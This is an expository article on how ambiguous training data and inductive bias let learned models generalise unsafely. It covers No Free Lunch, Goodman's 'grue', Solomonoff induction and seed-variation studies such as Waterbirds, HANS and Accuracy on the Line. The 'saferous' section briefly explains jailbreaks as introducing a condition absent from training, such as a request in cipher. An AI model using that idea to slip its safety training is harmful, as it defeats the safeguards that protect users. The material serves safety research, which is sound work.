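# How ambiguous training data and inductive bias lead learned models to generalise unsafely

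## Why training data never settle on a single rule

Machine learning produces a computer program from examples instead of hand-written rules. An engineer collects inputs together with the right answers, such as labelled photographs. During *training*, an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model (today usually a neural network) until its outputs match those answers. During *testing*, the engineer measures the model's accuracy on examples from the same collection that were left out of training. If the accuracy is high enough, the model moves to *deployment*, where people use it on inputs whose answers nobody knows yet.

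Safety researchers study a failure in which the training examples fit more than one rule and the model learns one that nobody wanted. Testing doesn't reveal the problem because the test examples come from the same collection as the training examples. In deployment, the model keeps applying the wrong rule, competently and with full confidence.

A standard example is the bird classifier in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The team built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, with water behind most water birds and land behind most land birds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a water bird on land. They trained ResNet50, a widely used image network, to tell the two classes of bird apart. It classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3% accuracy on the test set as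 a whole, but only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

A *cue* is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in training, such as the bird's shape or the background. A *candidate rule* is any rule that fits the training data. The *intended rule* is the one the designers want (go by the bird), and any other candidate is a *proxy rule*. Training data are *ambiguous* when two or more candidate rules fit them equally well but disagree on some new inputs. A learner's *inductive bias* is everything other than the data that makes it prefer one candidate to another: its architecture, optimiser, starting weights and any earlier training. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model received in training and those it receives later, and inputs of the new kind are *out-of-distribution*. A *conflict test* uses inputs on which the intended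 rule and a proxy rule give different answers, such as a photograph of a duck in a meadow.

The 56 water birds pictured on land in the Waterbirds training data rule out the rule "go by the background", but not "go by the background, except in these particular pictures". The network classified all 56 correctly. Its accuracy was perfect on the training data but only 60.0% on new pictures, a large gap that one would expect if it had learned something like the second rule.

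Sagawa and colleagues improved the result by giving the training procedure more than the labels. They marked each training image with its combination of bird and background, and minimised the loss on the worst-off group instead of the average loss. With ordinary settings, this raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%. When they also kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, accuracy rose to 84.6% with a heavy penalty on large weights and 86.0% with early stopping. A later comparison in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports 91.4% for the same approach. But a model can also rely on misleading cues within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing methods lose accuracy again when the mix of species within the minority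 group changes, and that one of them, PDE, drops by about 34.7%. In each case, the improvement depended on someone knowing in advance which cue was unreliable. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about network architectures in *Exactness at Inference*, finding that every known repair for failures outside the training distribution works because a person built in the right structure beforehand.

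### Counting the rules that fit

The core of the No Free Lunch theorems, a family of results associated mainly with David Wolpert's work in the 1990s, is the number of candidate rules that exist when nothing restricts them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version whose proof uses only counting.

With n possible inputs and k possible labels, there are k^n rules that assign one label to every input. Observing the right label for m of the inputs leaves the other n − m free, so k^(n−m) rules fit the data. Fixing the label of any one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so exactly k^(n−m−1) of the fitting rules give it that label. This number is the same for every label, so a vote among all the fitting rules on an unseen input is always a tie.

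A learner that uses only the training examples makes the same prediction whichever of those rules is true. Averaged over all of those rules, its prediction for an unseen input is right one time in k. According to the Santa Fe Institute, an algorithm can therefore be a bit better than another in most circumstances only by being far worse in the rest.

Testing does not solve this problem. Suppose a learner picks a random rule that fits the training data, checks it on a test set, and repeats until a rule passes. That rule fits both sets, but on every other input it is as random as the first rule picked.

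Some rules are surely more likely than others in the real world, but this helps only a learner that already favours the likelier ones. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, stresses that the theorems do not depend on all rules being equally likely. Loosely speaking, as many prior distributions over rules favour algorithm A over algorithm B as favour B over A.

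Ebtekar and colleagues make this concrete with n = k = 19, so that inputs and labels are both the numbers 0 to 18 and arithmetic wraps around at 19, as on a clock with nineteen hours. The learner observes f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. What is f(0)? Some 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit the three observations, and about 15 quintillion of them (19^15) give each possible answer. Most people would guess

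f₁(x) = x, which predicts f(0) = 0.

But another function fits just as well:

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (modulo 19), which predicts f(0) = 9.

The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so it does not show up in the data at all.

Statistical theory favours choosing from a small class of rules, because a rule from a small class that fits the training data will probably fit new data too. By that standard the cubic seems to overfit, since this arithmetic has 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less and only 361 straight lines. Nineteen of those polynomials pass through the three points, one for each possible value of f(0), so the larger class leaves the question as open as before. Among the straight lines only f₁ fits, and the answer is 0. But the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b also make up a class of 361, and in that class only f₂ fits and the answer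 is 9. Ebtekar and colleagues chose its leading terms to match f₂, but nobody could tell that from the three observations alone. A general preference for low degree isn't safe either, since it does very badly on a function as simple as rounding down to the nearest ten. The answer therefore depends on the class of hypotheses as well as the data, as Rocha and colleagues also argue, and somebody or something has to choose that class.

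### "Grue" and "saferous"

Philosophers met this problem before computer scientists did. In the 1940s and 1950s Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and observed before some future date t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but people take this evidence to support "all emeralds are green" and not "all emeralds are grue". Warren (2021) summarises Goodman's new riddle of induction as, roughly, the challenge of explaining and vindicating that habit.

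Goodman argued that "grue" seems like an artificial compound with a date hidden inside only because we start with the words "green" and "blue". A speaker who grew up with "grue" and its companion "bleen" (blue if observed before t, green otherwise) could define "green" as "grue before t and bleen afterwards". To that speaker, "green" is the odd compound with a date in it. To mark the difference between "green" and "grue", Goodman called "green" projectible, meaning fit to extend to new cases. But *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) observes that this names the solution without supplying it.

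Scholars disagree about which old problem the No Free Lunch theorems formalise. Schurz, in *Inductive Scepticism and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, regards Wolpert's theorem as a mathematical proof of David Hume's scepticism, the view that past experience gives no rational ground for expectations about the future. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that the theorems correspond to Goodman's riddle instead. Lauc's reading is more useful for studying trained models, because a bird classifier will certainly carry some pattern forward from its training images, but the images contain several patterns it could carry forward.

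Ebtekar and colleagues apply the riddle to AI safety. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding in deployment. Call a response "saferous" if E holds and the response is safe, or if E does not hold and the response is dangerous. An engineer who trains an AI system on safe responses has also trained it on saferous ones, with the same procedure and the same data. E need not be a date. If every training conversation were in ordinary prose, E could be "the request is in ordinary prose", and it would stop holding when a user sent a request in cipher. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a language model to drop its safety training, amount to introducing a condition that was absent from training.

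### Why more data of the same kind do not help

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows why a larger training set is no remedy by itself. For two rules A and B and data D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The left side is the odds between the two rules after the data, and the last factor is the odds before. The middle factor, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable each rule makes the data. When both rules fit equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A learner that initially favours "safe" over "saferous" by a thousand to one will therefore still do so after any number of examples, so long as E holds in all of them. If a learner starts with no preference among the k^n rules, it will have none among the k^(n−m) rules that fit the data, and will assign probability 1/k to each possible label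 for an unseen input.

Examples on which the rules conflict do change the odds between them. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, a correct label on a conflict image has probability 0.95 under the intended rule and 0.05 under the proxy, so each such image multiplies the odds in favour of the intended rule by 19. The 56 water birds on land would therefore make the plain background rule extremely improbable. But they don't count against "background, with a list of exceptions", which fits them too, and the intended rule's only advantage over that one is a higher prior probability. The network's 60.0% is therefore evidence about its inductive bias at least as much as about the pictures.

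Counting shows that dangerous rules exist and that the data cannot exclude them, but not that they are likely, since a learner's prior may give them almost no weight. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses this distinction in a safety argument for AI systems that only make predictions. The argument sorts predictors into bands of equal training loss. Under a reference distribution μ, let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and let C be the factor by which the training process can increase that share. Then, under certain conditions, the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor is at most C × R at every step. The paper argues that R is small, and that C should be small too because the training objective is "consequence-invariant", meaning roughly that a prediction's effects on the world are not counted in its score.

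This argument has the right form for an answer to "saferous" because it addresses the prior and what training does to it, but it depends heavily on μ. If μ were uniform over all rules, dangerous answers to an unseen input would be as common as any others. The claim that they are rare therefore requires a μ that already gives more weight to harmless rules, and that extra weight has to come from something other than the training examples.

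### Learning the bias from earlier tasks

Experience is the obvious place to look for a reason to prefer one rule over another. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered Goodman by appealing to evolution. He argued that green things strike people as similar because recognising them was useful to their ancestors, while recognising grue things was not. Engineers reason in much the same way when they choose an architecture because it worked on earlier problems.

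Ebtekar and colleagues show that past tasks are informative about the next task only for a learner that already assumes some particular resemblance between tasks. They call this result meta-No Free Lunch. It holds even if a learner faces N prediction problems in turn and sees the complete correct rule for each one afterwards. Each problem has k^n possible rules. If these rules are numbered, the series of problems is itself a single function from a problem's place in the series to the number of its rule. The counting argument therefore applies again, with k^n in place of the number of labels. After m problems, each of the k^n rules comes next in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of the possible continuations, so the rules are tied again.

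They also illustrate this with animals. Each creature in an infinite population is born with one fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those that return the same number survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the population began with all functions in equal proportion, one in nineteen of the remaining creatures survives a new input on day four, the same fraction as if there had been no earlier selection. They argue that real evolution did better because it started from an uneven population, since molecules fall into arrangements that compute simple functions more often than into ones that compute complicated functions. Quine's explanation may well be right about how people came to see green as they do, but it presupposes a bias, so it cannot explain the origin of all bias.

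### Is there a bias that suits every problem?

Most people who prefer f(x) = x to the cubic will say that it is simpler, and neural networks also show a measurable preference for simple functions. But "simple" is hard to define. The usual measure is the length of the shortest description, which depends on the language. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" needs a longer description. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior can pass as a preference for simplicity, because we can give each item a code whose length is the logarithm of one over its probability, rounded up, so that the most probable items have the shortest codes. Some philosophers have tried to restrict the choice of language. Scorzato argues in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that we must characterise the complexity of a model's assumptions together with the concept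 of direct measurement, so that the choice of vocabulary is no longer free.

The most ambitious proposal for a general-purpose bias is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It forecasts by taking a weighted average of the predictions of all possible computer programs. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of its length, and programs that predict badly lose weight. Forecasts are scored by log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the actual outcome shrinks. The total loss of the weighted average exceeds that of any single program by at most log(1/w), where w is the program's starting weight. For a program 100 bits long, the difference is at most about 100 bits, however long the sequence being predicted. No computer can carry out the scheme exactly, because that would require knowing which programs run for ever without producing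 more output.

Ebtekar and colleagues defend a modified version. They take its central idea from Schurz, which is that a learner need only compete with methods that are *accessible* to it. A method with next year's sports results written into its code would predict them very well, but a learner cannot be faulted for not using it. Schurz's own strategy, "meta-induction", follows whichever available prediction methods have the best record. Wolpert (2023) classes it as one of several known exceptions to No Free Lunch, which exploit correlations between the errors of different algorithms, and objects that it favours a prior at odds with statistical physics. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that the strategy is not bound to any particular prior.

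Accessibility depends on what information the learner already has. The title is enough to convey *Hamlet* to someone who knows the play by heart, but someone with nothing to go on needs more or less the full text. Ebtekar and colleagues call all of a learner's existing information its vantage point, and represent it as a store of data q that every program may consult. If q includes a Python interpreter, it matters little which language the theory started from. They prove that a rival method can beat Solomonoff induction with access to q only to the extent that the rival's code contains information about the data that q lacks, up to a constant, and that no short procedure can be expected to create such information. This guarantees that no realistic alternative will do substantially better than Solomonoff induction, though not that Solomonoff induction will predict well. It also breaks the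 symmetry between the two functions on nineteen numbers. A short program can settle on f(x) = x after the first observation, but a program that picks out the cubic before seeing all three observations would need the equivalent of those observations already written into it.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that the classical theory can guide real machine learning. Sterkenburg argues that every learning method a computer can run succeeds in some circumstances because it makes restrictive assumptions that fail in others. The main support is an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence by computing the predictor's forecast at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. So no runnable predictor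 is reliable on all computable patterns, and any practical approximation to Solomonoff induction loses the one property that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg adds that the choice of universal computer, the machine on which one measures program length, can change the probability of a given sequence by any amount. With a suitable choice, every existing algorithm counts as an approximation to the ideal. In Sterkenburg's view, this makes the advice to approximate the ideal nearly empty, and researchers would do better to consider which bias their algorithm has and which it should have.

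The store q partly resolves this, because including a learner's own languages and background data makes the choice of machine much less arbitrary than in the classical theory. Putnam's argument still holds, and Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute it. They offer their predictor as an ideal for unlimited computing time and state that its guarantee fails if one only counts right and wrong answers. Trained networks run on actual computers, so Sterkenburg's conclusion applies to them.

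The guarantee covers only the total loss over a whole sequence. A small total still allows one very bad prediction when circumstances change, which matters for safety. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a universal predictor that has followed a sequence from the start. After a long enough run of zeros, it assigns almost no probability to the next digit being 1. If a 1 then arrives, the predictor is confidently wrong, but no accessible rival would have done better. A bird classifier is in the same position if nothing in its training or background information suggests that a species might appear outside its usual scenery.

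Waterbirds did contain at least 56 such hints, and Ebtekar and colleagues ask whether the reliance on background is a fault of the algorithm or the best inference that the data support. If an ideal learner with the same information would also go by the background, the algorithm is not at fault, and the designers need to work out what they know that the learner does not. If the ideal learner would go by the bird, a better algorithm could too. Nobody can run the ideal learner to find out, but the answer probably depends on q, because listing the exceptions is a relatively short description only for a learner with no compact way to describe a duck. The network in the 2019 experiment had already been trained on other images and still managed only 60.0%, which is some reason to suspect the algorithm.

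## Models that score the same in testing and differ in use

A single trained network, such as the Waterbirds classifier, shows only one of the rules its training procedure can produce. Training involves random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the examples, which a computer generates from a number called the *random seed*. An engineer can retrain the network on the same data, changing only the seed, and check whether the new copy behaves differently.

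In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) used this idea to study the training procedures, or pipelines, behind a range of practical systems. They call a pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those models may still follow different rules on other data. An engineer cannot tell them apart by test score, so whether the finished model follows the intended rule is partly a matter of luck.

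This differs from what they call a structural failure, where a proxy rule gets a better test score than the intended rule. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph didn't show, so the most accurate model on those data had to use the ink, and any well-trained copy would share the fault. In a pipeline that is merely underspecified, a model could follow the intended rule without losing any test accuracy, and the faults should vary from copy to copy.

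### Forecasting an epidemic from early cases

The problem also occurs in models simple enough to work through by hand. A standard model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered. If β is the rate at which the disease spreads and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious, the number of infected people changes at the rate

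dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D.

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Early case counts therefore determine the difference β − 1/D, but not β or D separately. If the difference is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give the same early growth, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and only about 4.5% in the second.

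D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this same model, so the forecaster had the right equations and only had to estimate the parameter values. They still found pairs of values that fitted the early cases identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as how the infection progresses in individual patients and how often people meet.

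The same thing happens with real genetic data. Many pairs of genetic variants occur together so regularly that either variant can stand in for the other in a prediction. The team used the records of mostly British volunteers to build 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each with a different choice of stand-ins. All did about equally well on British test data, but their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the predictors' accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135.

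### What changes when only the seed changes

Nobody can list all the equally good versions of a deep network, so the team sampled them by training several copies that differed only in the seed or another small detail. They confirmed that the copies scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, then ran *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to reveal a particular behaviour (a conflict test is one kind). They examined how much the copies differed on these tests, whether the ordinary score predicted the differences, and whether the differences were too systematic to be sampling noise. This method tends to underestimate the problem because a few seeds cover only a small part of what a pipeline could return.

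For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images, by *fine-tuning* it on ImageNet. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets.

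| Test images | ResNet50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet50 copies' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions. The copies' total accuracy on it barely varied, but two copies typically gave different answers on 50.9% of the images, compared with 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. Some of this disagreement follows from low accuracy, because two networks that are usually wrong can be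 wrong in different ways.

The medical examples are closer to real use. One model detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, from photographs of the eye. The team made ten copies that differed only in their random starting point for fine-tuning, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from training. The copies' scores varied more on these pictures than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was expected because there were only 287 pictures from the new camera type, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a test that allowed for this still gave a p-value of 0.007. Two of the copies also gave probabilities that were almost equally reliable on the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability on the fifth.

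A similar experiment with a model for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy on one of the four skin types tested varied more between copies than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03), but accuracy on the other three did not.

Their study of kidney injury is more informative because it identifies a cue, the time of day. The model uses hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, and the data covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors order blood tests at unusual hours for patients who worry them, so the time of a test helps to predict the diagnosis, even though it partly reflects hospital routine. The team used five seeds for each of three designs to train 15 networks, which scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the ordinary test. When the team shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests irrelevant to the diagnosis, the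 scores fell and spread out. Two networks that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. A network trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so the networks did not need that cue to score well. The problem was therefore an underspecified pipeline rather than a structural failure.

### One hundred copies of BERT

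The best-known language experiment of this kind, reported in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

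All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. They also made many of the same mistakes. Of the 9,815 examples, all the copies were right on 6,526 and all were wrong on 526.

The conflict test, a dataset called HANS, checks for proxy rules such as "if all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, the first implies the second". This rule fails when subject and object change places, since a doctor can visit a lawyer without the lawyer visiting the doctor. On examples of that kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Across the whole category of examples where shared words are misleading, it ranged from 5% to 55% (guessing would score 50%). So the pipeline favoured the proxy rule, though how far a copy relied on it varied with the seed, and no copy had securely learned the grammar.

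*Loss* is the error measure that training is designed to reduce. It can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is a possible setting of the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports Juneja and colleagues' finding that the copies that used grammar lie in a different basin of this landscape from those that relied on shared words. This suggests two distinct solutions rather than random variation around one.

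However, some differences between seeds are noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated variation in its true accuracy was only 0.21 points. The rest came from the limited size of the test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of the variation was real. A range from 0% to 66% is far too wide for this kind of noise to explain.

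D'Amour and colleagues then varied the seed in BERT's pretraining as well, using five pretrained models and 20 fine-tuned copies of each. The ordinary score had almost no rank correlation with the HANS score (0.07). They also tested whether the models used gender stereotypes to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy on the ordinary task was between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Copies with the same pretraining seed tended to cluster, so part of this difference existed before fine-tuning.

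### Language models with almost the same loss

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that two language models can have almost the same loss, even on unlimited test data, and still differ in ways that matter to their users. The extra loss from using a model q to predict text that follows the distribution p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

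KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. Each text counts in proportion to its probability p(x). A text that never occurs adds nothing to the sum, and a very rare one adds almost nothing. The loss therefore leaves the response to an unprecedented prompt open, much as three observations left f(0) open in the example with nineteen numbers.

One experiment trained models on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. Two rules describe these strings: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as abaa breaks the second rule, so it cannot occur in the training data, but a model could still add enough b's to make the numbers equal. A small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) did this 43.7% of the time on average over 20 seeds, ranging from 34% to 63%.

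Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more versions, adding examples of how to complete such prompts. The version with helpful examples made the numbers equal 83% of the time, and the version with harmful examples never did. The three losses were nearly the same, at 0.0215 for ordinary training, 0.0199 with helpful examples and 0.0223 with harmful ones. Models with similar losses can therefore behave very differently. Reaching these extremes took deliberate intervention, though, so the range from 34% to 63% is a better guide to what ordinary training does.

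Their argument about *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, is a mathematical proof. It starts from a distribution p for which earlier work had proved that in-context learning succeeds once the prompt contains enough examples. They construct q by copying p everywhere except at the final answer of prompts with n examples in the right format. There they shift just enough probability to make the second most likely answer the most likely one. The extra loss is at most

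log[2/(1 − δ)] × cⁿ,

where δ is the new gap between the two answers and c is a number below 1 that limits how likely a text is to keep to the format for one more example. As n grows, the bound shrinks towards zero, but q still gives the wrong answer. This proves that a low loss does not guarantee in-context learning. It gives no reason to expect that training would ever produce a model like q, and real language models do learn in context. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to their inductive bias.

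Two models can give identical outputs for every input and still respond differently to fine-tuning, because their weights differ. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing its outputs. Training the larger network in the ordinary way led to a different solution with the same loss, but the two solutions differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning. This matters for safety because developers want to know how easily someone could fine-tune a model for harmful tasks, and they can't judge that from its loss.

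### Seeds in more recent language models

In the last two years, researchers have retrained larger language models with new seeds, and most have found that standard scores hardly change. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of models, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights). The course of training was highly consistent across runs, apart from some outliers. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model.

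An underspecified pipeline can also produce stable scores, so they cannot rule the problem out. Comparing the copies' predictions is a more direct test. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between copies during training. The copies quickly became similar, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest never reconverged. The copies agreed less on rare tokens and content words than on common tokens and grammatical words. This weaker agreement on rare tokens fits the argument of Reizinger and colleagues, since rare text has little effect on the loss, but the faster reconvergence of larger models suggests that size reduces at least some of the ambiguity.

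*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) provides indirect evidence that models with similar losses can make different predictions. Five copies of a 300-million-parameter model had losses with a standard deviation of only about 0.008, but averaging the predictions of several copies lowered the loss. Averaging would not have helped if the copies had all made the same predictions.

There is less evidence about behaviour that matters to safety. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which repeats fine-tuning with three seeds to study cognitive biases in language models, notes that such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) argues that researchers should check individual predictions as well as total scores. It cites an analysis of 85 language-processing papers in which more than half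 used seeds in potentially risky ways and 24 relied on a single fixed seed. The largest model that these studies trained from scratch with several seeds has 3 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, so it is unclear how much the seed affects those systems' behaviour.

### Accuracy on the line

The main evidence that ordinary tests are informative after all comes from image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple methods that copy the label of the most similar training example to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on the ordinary test against its accuracy on data from another source. When they rescaled both axes with the standard probit transform, the points often lay close to a straight line.

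R² is the share of variation that such a line explains. It was 0.995 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and tested on a newly collected version of it. It was 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Accuracy was usually lower on the new data, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved the model along the line rather than off it.

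The apparent conflict between these results and those of D'Amour and colleagues comes mostly from the different ranges of models compared. Suppose accuracy on new data has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across a large collection of models. Leaving the rescaling aside, an R² of 0.99 still allows typical deviations of 1.5 points from the line, about as large as the bigger seed effects in the ImageNet table. D'Amour and colleagues compared copies with almost identical ordinary scores, so they could observe only these deviations. The line is therefore much more useful for choosing between a weak model and a strong one than between two strong ones.

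Miller and colleagues also give a mathematical account of when to expect a line. In their model, the two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions. The new data differ from the old by a rescaling and by a shift in a random direction. If a linear classifier has accuracy A on the old data and A′ on the new, then with probability at least 1 − p,

|Φ⁻¹(A′) − kΦ⁻¹(A)| ≤ C√[log(2/p)/d].

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, k is the slope of the line, and C grows with the size of the random shift relative to the spread of the clouds. As d increases, the right side shrinks and the points approach the line, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to the one direction the classifier uses.

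This proof requires the shift to be independent of the classifier. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift, the relationship can break down. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate this with two versions of a simple random-feature network that have the same test error. When they design a small shift against one version, its error roughly triples, while the other's barely changes. We should therefore expect a linear relationship when the change in the data is unrelated to the cues the models use, and be much less confident of one when the change affects those cues directly.

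### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, where the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Large variation remained even after averaging the results for each type of model over ten training runs. Another exception was CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise added, for which R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the pictures.

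Accuracy in a new setting can also fall as accuracy in the familiar setting rises. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each with different seeds and for different lengths of time. They also used a method that encourages copies to rely on different features. Among the retrained versions of nearly every network, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as accuracy at the familiar hospitals rose. This pattern disappeared when they kept only the models with the longest standard training and plotted all ten networks together. The points then formed a vertical line, because the models had similar accuracy at the familiar hospitals but very different accuracy at the new one. Teney and colleagues conclude that earlier studies missed inverse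 patterns because they sampled too narrow a range of models.

A vertical line is a sign of underspecification. A falling line indicates something closer to a structural failure, because models with better ordinary scores rely more on a misleading cue. Teney and colleagues found falling patterns to varying degrees in four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, an engineer who stops training at the best ordinary score will tend to miss the model that does best on new combinations of bird and background. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with features irrelevant to the task, can also be enough to produce a falling line.

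Even a good line for a whole dataset can hide failures in part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a search method for finding such parts. Salaudeen trained thousands of models in one setting and looked for examples in a second setting that the most accurate models got wrong, according to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*. The subsets were coherent in meaning rather than collections of odd pictures, which matters because any search for difficult examples will find some. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many benchmarks show a line because they leave out the changes in misleading cues that would harm a model.

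This limits attempts to predict a model's accuracy on new data before anyone has labelled them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposed estimating accuracy from how often pairs of models agree, which requires no labels and often follows a similar line to accuracy. But *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they failed on datasets whose subgroups involve a strong misleading cue. On subgroups without one, they ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

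## Several usable cues inside one learned representation

Two copies of a network that score the same in testing but behave differently afterwards must differ internally. One copy may never have encoded the intended cue, or both may have encoded it and one gave it too little weight. The second problem would be much easier to repair.

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. A *representation* of an input is the list that some layer computes from it and later layers use to produce the output. Suppose a bird classifier's final representation has only two numbers, b for the bird and g for the background, each equal to +1 for water and −1 for land. The last layer computes the score w₁b + w₂g and answers "water bird" if the score is positive. If b = g in every training picture, the score is always (w₁ + w₂)b, so the data constrain only the sum of the weights. Setting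 (w₁, w₂) to (1, 0), (0, 1) or (½, ½) gives the same score for every training picture. For a duck in a meadow, where b = 1 and g = −1, the three settings give scores of 1, −1 and 0.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that a network's score for a Waterbirds picture is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

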